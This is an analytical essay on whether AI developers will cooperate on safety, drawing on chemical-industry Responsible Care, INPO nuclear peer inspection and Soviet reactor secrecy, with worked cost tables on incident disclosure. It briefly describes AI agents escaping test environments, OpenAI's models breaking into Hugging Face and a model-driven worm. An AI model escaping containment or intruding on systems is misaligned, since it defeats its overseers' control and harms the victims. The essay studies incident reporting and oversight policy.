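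Outsiders in the 1980s did not distinguish much between chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant judged companies separately. Barnett and King write that Congress charged all chemical producers for Superfund clean-ups because officials could not tell which of them had filled the toxic dumps.

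The industry's main trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership. It wrote six codes with more than 100 management practices, covering subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and talking to neighbours. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

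### Emissions, share prices and accidents

King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. American plants have had to report their toxic chemical releases since 1987, which gave the researchers ten years of data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant would normally emit given its size and product. A plant that emitted more counted as dirty for its type.

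Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The safer conclusion is that membership did not help. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress even though companies outside the programme were improving as fast or faster.

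King and Lenox discuss weaknesses in their study. Members may have counted their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The models also explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

Barnett and King asked whether accidents at one company did less damage to the others once the programme existed. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, all of which had injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they calculated the abnormal stock returns over five days of other companies with chemical operations, 735 in all.

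Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average drop was about 1.1 percent, and after that it was negligible. The companies that had the accidents lost about 1 percent on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s an accident at another company in the same business was roughly as bad for shareholders as one at their own.

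Barnett and King found that the improvement came from accidents at members' plants, which did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Members had no more protection than anyone else when another company had an accident, so joining protected a company's competitors from its own mistakes. This pattern is hard to explain by the public forgetting Bhopal by the 1990s, since people would have forgotten it whichever company had the next accident. Barnett and King also added the number of days since the disaster to their model, and it explained almost nothing.

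Companies outside the programme got the same protection without contributing, so it is also hard to explain why any joined. King and Lenox found that members tended to be large, well-known companies whose business was concentrated in chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Chemical companies also buy a lot from one another, which lets a large member put pressure on its suppliers.

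The two studies are compatible if Responsible Care worked mainly by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears about it, though he did not expect it to be safe all the time. Barnett and King think this openness made later accidents less alarming, but they did not measure how much any company communicated.

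This is a problem for premise 4, because companies can respond to a shared penalty by reducing the penalty without preventing accidents. If they succeed, they also have less reason to make one another safer. In the earlier example with four developers, B saved $150 million a year by giving its rivals a safety method when a catastrophe would cost every developer $5 billion. If a publicity campaign cut that cost to $1 billion, the saving would fall to $30 million, less than the $100 million that sharing costs.

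But toxic emissions are a poor measure of accident risk, because they are a routine part of production and a plant can emit a lot without having an accident. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied accidents at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so members might have fewer accidents only because careful companies are more likely to join. To account for this, the researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made some companies more likely to join and which they assumed had no direct effect on accidents. They found that the programme reduced accidents.

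If they are right, members improved on what the public punished most severely and neglected what it noticed less. That would support the argument about AI, since the public would certainly notice a catastrophe. But this interpretation depends on the assumption about regulatory pressure, and a company that inspectors are pursuing over pollution might well make improvements across its whole plant.

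### What inspection changed

The industry tightened the programme after this criticism. In its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the original codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. Independent audits of the management system later became compulsory too. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, called these features remarkable for a programme that may have begun as a way to head off regulation. Barnett and King add that the association reportedly began disciplining members who did too little.

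Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report which found that outside research by King and Lenox had contributed directly to the changes in the voluntary programme. They could do that research only because a 1986 law, which Congress passed largely in response to Bhopal, forced plants to publish their emissions. This binding disclosure rule cost companies fairly little and gave critics the data to show that the voluntary programme was weak.

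It is less clear how much the audits improved safety. An auditor of a management system confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, which doesn't establish that its plants have few serious accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data end in 2001, before most of this auditing began, so it can't explain the fall in accidents they found.

### Whether to admit an incident

An AI developer can often hide an accident, whereas a company usually can't hide one at a chemical plant. Suppose company A's agent escaped from a test six months before the hospital disaster and hurt nobody. Admitting this would cost A $400 million in lost customers and extra scrutiny. If A keeps quiet, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody finds out, in which case the cover-up would raise the cost to $1 billion.

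A also has something to gain from telling its rivals, because they can check their own agents for the same fault. Suppose this cuts each of three rivals' yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. A would have to pay the shared penalty of $5 billion if one of them failed, so the warning saves A an expected $150 million in the first year. But telling the rivals in confidence raises the chance of a leak to 25 percent.

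| What A does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0.20 × $1 billion | $200 million |
| Tells everyone | $400 million − $150 million | $250 million |
| Tells only its rivals | 0.25 × $1 billion − $150 million | $100 million |

A does best by telling its rivals and nobody else. Without a shared penalty, A would gain nothing from warning them and would keep quiet. The numbers are invented, but they show that a shared penalty can give a company a reason to tell its competitors about an incident while hiding it from everyone else.

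B would always want to hear about A's escape, but whether B wants the public to hear about it depends on whether the public would blame A alone or all developers. B would welcome the publicity if hospitals would switch from A's agent to B's, but if they would stop using agents altogether, B has as much reason as A to keep the incident among developers. An industry in that position might become quite good at warning its own members while regulators, hospitals and patients learn nothing.

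Raising the chance of discovery makes silence less attractive. If that chance were 30 percent, keeping quiet would cost A $300 million, and A would rather tell everyone than nobody. A government could also make reporting less damaging to developers, as aviation regulators do for pilots by keeping their reports of their own mistakes confidential. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial after an AI incident can prolong the harm, because regulators and courts don't get the information they need to act.

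### Leningrad, 1975

On November 30, 1975, operators at the Leningrad nuclear plant were restarting a reactor after an unplanned shutdown when power surged in one part of the core, damaging the fuel and releasing radioactive material. The reactor was an RBMK, the Soviet design also used at Chernobyl. Soviet specialists investigated and learned a good deal about how hard the reactor was to control at low power with few control rods in the core. The authorities kept the accident secret and gave the operators of other RBMK reactors no proper account of it. In April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were running their reactor at low power with too few control rods in the core before it exploded.

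Officials and designers had a reason for this secrecy because they had staked their reputations on the RBMK, and admitting a problem with one reactor would have cast doubt on all of them. The motive was not commercial, since Soviet plants did not compete for customers. The industry's organisation made the secrecy worse, because the ministry that ran the Leningrad plant was also responsible for nuclear weapons and was used to secrecy, while a different ministry ran Chernobyl.

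An episode in 1983 gives some reason to doubt that openness would have prevented Chernobyl, since someone also has to make operators act on the faults they hear about. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut an RBMK reactor down, could briefly increase its power. This time the designers did inform the other plants, and said that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. They never followed this up, apparently because people thought that the dangerous conditions would not arise.

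### How the incidents of 2026 came out

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the victim of the attack by OpenAI's models, published the first public report of it, having little reason to hide it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that this was typical. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had broken into, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

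*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that after OpenAI's admission, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. The calculation above suggests why the admissions came close together. The second or third company to admit an incident attracts less attention than the first, and staying silent has become riskier because journalists and researchers are already looking for more cases.

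The word "discovered" suggests that some of these companies had not known about their own incidents. A developer that must report whatever it finds has some reason not to look hard, so a reporting law may do little good unless it also requires developers to monitor their tests. Rules for frontier developers would also miss some dangers. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto experiment in which openly available models, running on ordinary local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, there might be no developer to report it.

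### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The leading developers have had an organisation for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum, since July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its *Progress Update* describe what it covers:

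- flaws in models, such as *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
- attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them;
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to build biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members have since shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. A developer's own mistakes, such as a badly isolated test, do not fit neatly into any of these categories, although a member could choose to describe one when sharing a better procedure. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* treats reporting an incident to an authority within a fixed period as separate from sharing information.

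All of this is voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear. If company A belonged to the forum and said nothing about its agent's escape, it would breach no duty to share, and company B might never learn of the escape.

Even so, the forum is some of the best evidence for premise 4, because its members began to cooperate before any of the incidents of 2026. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, a mild form of mutual inspection. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found one OpenAI model better aligned than its own, and two others easier to misuse. The companies published results partly unflattering to themselves, which members of Responsible Care seldom did in that programme's early years.

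Companies would probably exchange lists of jailbreaks even if they did not fear a shared penalty after one company's disaster. The lists are easy to copy, and they are useful to the company that receives them whether or not a disaster leads to new laws, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. Spending $100 million a year to make competitors safer would be much stronger evidence that a developer feared a shared penalty, but no developer is known to have done so.

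More ambitious plans came after the break-in. By August 6 an alliance that includes Nvidia had announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. In September OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). These companies reacted within weeks or months, while the chemical industry took five years, but both industries made their larger plans after an incident had frightened them.

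### Auditors who can't punish anyone

The White House Accord of September 2026 goes further than the early Responsible Care programme in one respect, because the companies that signed it promised to hire outside auditors. An auditor who finds a serious problem can tell the company's board. But because the accord is voluntary, the auditor can't fine the company or stop it from releasing a model.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to impose them because its members are reluctant to punish one another. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which had a federal regulator behind it. In a later summary for Tuck, King similarly finds that effective programmes use the threat of regulation, or pressure from campaigners, to discipline their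 members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

By that standard, the accord includes checking but little discipline. The bills before Congress are a kind of threat, and in June the administration showed that it could shut down a company's models when it wanted to, but neither depends on what an auditor finds. Customers could supply some discipline if, for example, hospitals refused to buy an agent whose developer had failed its audit, but they would first have to see the audit result.

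If careless developers can sign the same safety accord as careful ones, a signature doesn't help a hospital choose between them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses *adverse selection*, in which poor performers join a programme because it makes them look like good ones. King and Lenox's figures suggest that this happened in Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than comparable companies.

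Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to do this without government oversight. The three companies know far more about frontier models than most regulators do, so they could write good standards, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that enforcing them will be harder.

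### The joint statement on cryptography

In an unusual example of cooperation, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on December 5, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). They disclosed that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing its own unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

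The companies had good reason to act together, because a working attack published by either would have harmed both of them and nearly everyone else who uses the internet. Even vague warnings had already caused trouble. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, as investors tried to make sense of conflicting messages from government and industry. The administration issued its own statement alongside the companies', and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the companies' responsible conduct to their promises under the accord.

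The companies withheld their methods but announced no pause in their research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Keeping the methods secret did not weaken either company's position in the race. Neither company was admitting a mistake, since the weaknesses are in the mathematics and had always been there. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what A would do after its own agent escaped.

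It is more useful as a model of how to disclose something dangerous. People who run vulnerable systems learned of the problem and the need to move to newer cryptography, as the companies plan to do by mid-2027, without attackers learning the method. Soviet officials could have warned RBMK operators in much the same way in 1975, and A could tell other developers which safeguard had failed without publishing instructions for bypassing it.

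The disadvantage is that nobody outside the companies and the government can check how promptly Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries, because both withheld the exact dates as well as the methods.

### What competitors may agree on

Antitrust law limits how far developers can cooperate on safety. In the United States, it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to break that rule, because it doesn't affect prices or how much anyone sells. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, since it resembles an agreement between manufacturers to limit production.

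Under US antitrust law, wanting to protect the public is not a sufficient defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing for work on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that engineers could not exempt themselves because they thought competition was dangerous. If AI developers agreed to slow down for the sake of safety, their defence would be rather similar.

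Punishing a member for breaking safety rules is also difficult, partly because of antitrust law, which protects customers from cartels. If an association's members jointly refuse to deal with a competitor, a court may treat this as a boycott, even if the competitor is careless. King and Lenox cite antitrust law as one reason why chemical companies relied on persuasion, as do Barnett and King.

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what information members could share. In a May 2026 brief, it called for clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Congress set a precedent in 2015 by passing a temporary antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI incidents would be fairly safe, particularly if the government received the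 same information as competitors.

An exemption for joint delays would need much more care, because the leading companies could use a delay to keep their lead. The government can avoid the problem by ordering the delay itself, or an independent body can publish a standard and leave each company to decide separately whether to follow it. Under present law, B can safely warn A about a fault in A's agent, but B would take a serious legal risk by agreeing with other developers to stop doing business with A until A had fixed the fault.

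## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators send engineers to inspect one another's plants, report faults to one another, and must help to pay if another operator's reactor harms the public. AI developers have mostly only discussed such measures. The inspections began after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the plants became much more reliable over the following decades. This history is probably the best case for premise 5, that rules and programmes introduced after a disaster make practice safer.

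### The accident and the two responses

On March 28, 1979, a minor fault in a cooling circuit caused the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, to shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* explains that a relief valve failed to close, which let much of the water drain away, but the instruments did not show this. The operators couldn't work out what was wrong, and part of the core melted. Some radiation escaped, and the damage, clean-up and lawsuits cost billions of dollars.

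The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, issued an action plan within a year. Because the operators had misread the situation, the plan focused on better control rooms and more training. The NRC also inspected plants more often and required more detailed reports of abnormal events. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that in the late 1980s the NRC kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe.

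The companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. By the end of 1980, every company running or building an American nuclear plant had joined. Training expanded under the two programmes. The industry had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 in 1988, while the number of working reactors grew by only two-thirds.

The companies' motive was close to the one in premise 4, although they acted on it only after the accident. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak, in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), think he was right, because other fuels can also produce electricity and a second accident might have closed every nuclear plant in the country. The standard history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each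 Other* (1994), takes its title from the remark and describes the surprising success of self-regulation in the industry.

### How INPO inspects a plant

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the process:

1. INPO writes standards with the industry's help. They often go beyond what the law requires.
2. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant. Some of them work for other nuclear companies. They examine operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch the control room crew deal with simulated emergencies.
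3. The team writes a report and rates the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose margin of safety is substantially reduced. The company's chief executive hears the rating privately at a closing meeting.
4. The company commits itself to specific corrections, and the next team checks them.
5. If the company does not respond, INPO goes to its chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership.

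INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, but the threat of suspension is serious because nuclear companies' insurance depends on membership. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure their own sites against the cost of stabilising and decontaminating a reactor. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only one insurer offers this cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is owned by the nuclear companies, reads INPO's reports and requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO membership is voluntary, but a company that left would find it very hard to meet the federal insurance requirement.

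Embarrassment also matters. According to Rees, chief executives saw one another's ratings at a closed session of their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among people who knew its rating. INPO says it keeps each rating private, and the practice may have changed. Lecture slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, list numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways INPO holds companies to account.

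The public does not see the reports. The NRC can read them at the plant, and if INPO finds a fault that federal law requires the company to report, INPO must make sure someone reports it. Members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage. Secrecy probably makes companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a good rating means a safe plant. Sharing AI incidents only among developers would probably have similar effects, encouraging candor but preventing outside checks.

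The companies that INPO inspects also run it, which is an obvious weakness. In 2007 its board consisted of 14 utility executives, and its budget of $81.6 million came mainly from members' dues. But the constant exchange of staff spreads good methods. Companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006, and each returned having seen how other companies did the job.

### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

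The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known test of INPO's power. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found its performance declining. A year later they gave it the lowest rating, 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive of its operator, Philadelphia Electric, that standards there were "unacceptably low". The NRC criticised the company's managers in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. The company made plans and reorganised. INPO noticed some improvement that autumn and raised the rating to 4.

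On March 24, 1987, the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The other was already shut down for refuelling. Company interviews later turned up reports of video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

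INPO's inspectors had not discovered this. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional, reported it to the NRC after they had failed to get the managers to act. Pate described this in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board. Austin (1988), a senior executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC. In it, Pate listed three years of warnings, blamed the head office for the plant's problems, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

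The chief executive and the chief operating officer both lost their jobs. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses Rees's account of this as evidence that INPO has considerable power. The Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* that the reactors stayed closed for two years, which cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record fine.

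The order of events makes INPO look less powerful than it does in Trout's summary. INPO had identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown, but the company changed little in response. Warnings from the NRC had not worked either. Pate's letter carried weight because the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. If engineers from company B had inspected company A before the hospital disaster and found its test environments badly isolated, A could likewise have spent two years promising to improve.

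### What one owner owes for another's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much reactor owners can owe the public after an accident, and now makes all of them share part of the cost. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage to the public exceeds that, owners pay an equal share of the rest for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). A 5 percent surcharge can raise that maximum to $165.9 million.

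Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage. Each reactor's share is

**($5 billion − $500 million) ÷ 95 ≈ $47 million**

so a company with ten reactors owes about $474 million, even if all ten have perfect safety records. Owners can spread the payments, because no reactor has to pay more than $24.7 million a year. The whole scheme can provide about $16.3 billion for one accident. Fukushima, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Above the limit, Congress would have to decide who pays, which is why critics call the act a subsidy.

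No accident has yet been expensive enough to require reactor owners to share the cost. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, well within the first layer of insurance.

This shared liability gives owners some reason to pay for INPO, but not a very strong one. Suppose every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole scheme. The owner of one reactor then expects to lose

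**94 × 0.0001 × $165.9 million ≈ $1.6 million a year**

because of accidents at the other 94. INPO's budget in 2007 came to roughly $0.8 million per reactor, so it would have to halve the risk at other plants for this saving alone to cover its cost. The 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, and INPO also makes an owner's own reactor safer. But a general shutdown would be far more expensive. Peach Bottom's two years of closure cost about $125 million per reactor, and if every plant in the country had closed for as long, replacement power would have cost much more.

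In the 1970s, each reactor's maximum share of the liability for an accident was $5 million. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, when INPO was almost nine years old. Trout's later observation that owners already shared liability in the 1970s, yet created INPO only after the accident, is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. We can't tell from this history what owners would have done if they had faced a large shared liability before 1979.

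### Fewer unplanned shutdowns

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so researchers usually count unplanned shutdowns instead. A sudden shutdown, called a *scram*, stresses the equipment, and operators can make mistakes while responding to it, as they did at Three Mile Island. INPO reports that a typical American plant had six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, and that by 2007 most had none. The NRC found that unplanned shutdowns fell nearly tenfold between 1985 and 2007.

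A long decline like this could have many causes. American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and about 91 percent in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak. The improvement had begun before the accident, so operators might simply have been getting better at their jobs.

David and colleagues tried to allow for this. They studied 47 plants that were in service before 1976, and followed 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991, from each restart to the next shutdown. Simple counts can mislead, because a plant that is closed for half the year has less time in which to fail, and plants fail more often just after a restart. The researchers therefore estimated the chance that a running plant would have an unplanned outage at each moment:

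**outage risk = usual risk that long after a restart × factor for the plant and period × adjustment for recent maintenance**

The average plant's chance of an unplanned outage on a given day was 0.80 times its 1976 to 1979 level in 1980 to 1985, and 0.51 times that level in 1986 to 1991. A plant with a 2 percent daily chance before the accident would thus have had a chance of about 1 percent in 1986 to 1991.

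Two details suggest that the reforms caused some of the improvement. Earlier research had found that nuclear plants improve mostly during their first ten years, quickly at first and then more slowly. But these plants improved faster in their second decade, when the new training programmes and control rooms were in place. The riskiest plants also improved most. Of the 15 with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. This is what would happen if inspectors concentrated on the worst plants and made them copy the best.

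The worst plants in any group tend to look better later, because some of them were only unlucky at first. David and colleagues reply that if luck explained the improvement, the best plants should have looked worse later, and mostly they did not. They also found that reactors on the same site, run by the same company, nearly always performed alike, while similar reactors run by different companies could perform very differently. This supports INPO's decision to inspect managers as well as machines.

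The study can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's. Both began their new programmes at about the same time and reached every plant, so no reactors had one without the other. The companies also had a commercial reason to improve. At the 27 plants with significant improvements, the researchers valued the reduction in lost output at $48 million a year. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead credits the protesters who had taught themselves enough engineering to challenge particular plants, and whose work the accident brought to wide attention.

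Some separate evidence favours strict regulators. Benson's *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. The reviewers may have found faults, or companies that expected a long review may have been more careful.

The number of outages is also an imperfect measure of danger. Before the accident, the reactor with the lowest outage risk of all 47 was the other one at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as the one that melted. One of Peach Bottom's reactors had significantly fewer unplanned outages in 1980 to 1985 than before, although INPO found the plant's management getting worse during those years. An AI developer could likewise misjudge its safety if it went by how rarely its agents crash.

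### When the plants had to compete

In 1979, local monopolies owned most nuclear plants, and state regulators set their prices. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states introduced competition, and about half the country's reactors passed to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some people expected the new owners to neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold to new owners with ones that stayed under price regulation. After the sales, the reactors with new owners had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, exposed their workers to less radiation, and produced more electricity. Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so an owner who sells electricity at market prices loses a great deal of money whenever the plant is closed, including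 when safety problems close it.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller improvement, which lost statistical significance when they left out 2008 and 2009. The safest reading is that competition did not make this measure worse, though whether it helped is uncertain.

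Hausman adds that the incentive depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. Without one, the owner might earn more by running a faulty reactor than by repairing it. That condition matters for AI because a developer can keep selling an agent with a dangerous flaw until it causes a disaster. If nobody can take the agent off the market before then, wanting to keep selling it gives the developer little reason to look for the flaw.

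### Davis-Besse

By 2002, INPO and the NRC had been inspecting plants under the new system for more than twenty years. That year, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid. Only about three-eighths of an inch of metal was holding back the coolant, according to Science 2.0's *Fukushima Report Questions US Nuclear Safety Culture*. The NRC had allowed the plant to keep running despite strong signs that it was not complying with the rules.

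The profit motive that Hausman describes may have been harmful here. An owner that loses money whenever its plant is closed will repair faults that would shut it down, but it also has a reason to delay inspections that require a shutdown. Unnoticed corrosion under the lid does not interrupt production until it is almost too late to prevent an accident.

INPO treated the corrosion at Davis-Besse as a warning to all its members. It published a report on the management failures behind the corrosion, every American plant carried out the recommendations, and in 2003 INPO began special visits to look for similar damage. Members of an expert committee on the lessons of Fukushima disagreed over what the case showed about the NRC. Some thought the NRC had been too close to the industry, while others pointed out that it had afterwards kept the plant closed and fined the operator.

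Both views are compatible with premise 5, which requires only that practice became safer. The near miss at Davis-Besse counts more against the hope that peer inspection and a regulator would each reliably catch what the other missed, because both missed the same thing.

### Reactors nobody finished or used

The reforms were expensive for companies that had done nothing wrong, and investors had already expected this, judging by the share prices of nuclear companies. Rothwell (1992) reports in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that licensing slowed in the late 1970s because of Three Mile Island and an earlier fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Companies also had to refit existing reactors. A new rule could force them to tear out finished work on a reactor under construction while interest on the loans accumulated.

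The most extreme case was the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost $5.5 billion. After the accident, the NRC began to require detailed plans for evacuating the area around a reactor, and the local government concluded that nobody could evacuate Long Island in time. When NRC staff declared the plant safe to operate in 1989, its owner was about to sell it to New York State for one dollar, in exchange for permission to raise electricity prices by up to 5 percent a year for ten years. The state dismantled the plant, which never produced power commercially. The owner had no part in the accident, but its customers still paid for the reactor.

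Companies began cancelling reactors years before the accident, so it does not explain all the cancellations of the 1970s and 1980s. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than companies had expected, interest rates were high, and American companies had placed their last orders for new reactors in 1978. The new rules made a bad investment worse, but nobody can say exactly how many of the cancelled plants would have opened without those rules.

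Cancelling reactors may have made people less safe in another way, because the power stations that replaced them often burned coal, and coal pollution kills people every year even without accidents. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that INPO's chief executive gave Congress 36 pages of testimony in 2019 without mentioning cost or the harm from other sources of electricity. The omission is understandable because INPO's job is to prevent nuclear accidents, but a government that wanted to save the most lives would have to consider those too.

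Safety rules can increase the risk of the accidents they are meant to prevent. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, argue that a new safety device affects the rest of the plant and can create new dangers. At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off early in the accident, which made it harder for the operators to find the one that mattered. Sensors that trip too easily also cause unnecessary scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns. Better instruments made these less common, which David and colleagues count as a gain in safety.

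AI safety measures could have the same problem. After the hospital disaster, a legislature might require every hospital to have a switch that instantly cuts off its AI agents. If the agents were running drug dispensing, a false alarm would stop that too. This is a reason to test safety measures together before requiring them, but not a reason to have fewer of them in general. The outage figures improved while the NRC was adding requirements, which suggests that the benefits usually outweighed this kind of harm.

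### What AI developers share with the utilities

AI developers resemble the nuclear companies of 1979 in the way that mattered most to McCarthy: one company's disaster could put them all out of business. There are fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear companies, so they should find it easier to agree on standards and notice who is ignoring them.

Most of the other conditions are less favourable.

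| Condition | American nuclear companies around 1979 | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Most had a local monopoly | They compete directly, and many customers can switch within weeks |
| Paying for safety | Regulated prices usually covered the cost | A developer that spends more may lose ground to a rival |
| Pace of change | A reactor runs for decades | Developers release new models several times a year |
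| Regulator | The NRC could close a plant | American developers need no federal licence |
| Insurance | The rules added after the accident made INPO membership hard to avoid | Nothing similar ties insurance to inspection by peers |

The most serious difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. A nuclear company in Pennsylvania lost nothing when an engineer from a Michigan company copied its maintenance methods, because the two companies sold electricity to different customers. An engineer from AI developer B who inspected developer A for two weeks might learn how A trains its models, and neither company could be sure that the engineer would not use that knowledge at B.

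INPO survived the arrival of competition in electricity, and its members say they still share safety information. New companies also continue to join, including TerraPower, which in July 2026 became the first advanced reactor developer to do so (American Nuclear Society, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). This is good evidence that an established body can keep competitors together, but much weaker evidence that competitors would create one. Electricity is also an unusual product, since one company's power is the same as another's and there are few secrets in it for a rival to steal.

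A visit every two years makes sense for a reactor, but an AI developer might release several generations of models between visits. Inspectors would have to stay inside the company, as some evaluators already do at Anthropic, or examine things that change slowly, such as how the company isolates its tests and whether managers listen to bad news. Most of Peach Bottom's problems were of this slow-changing kind.

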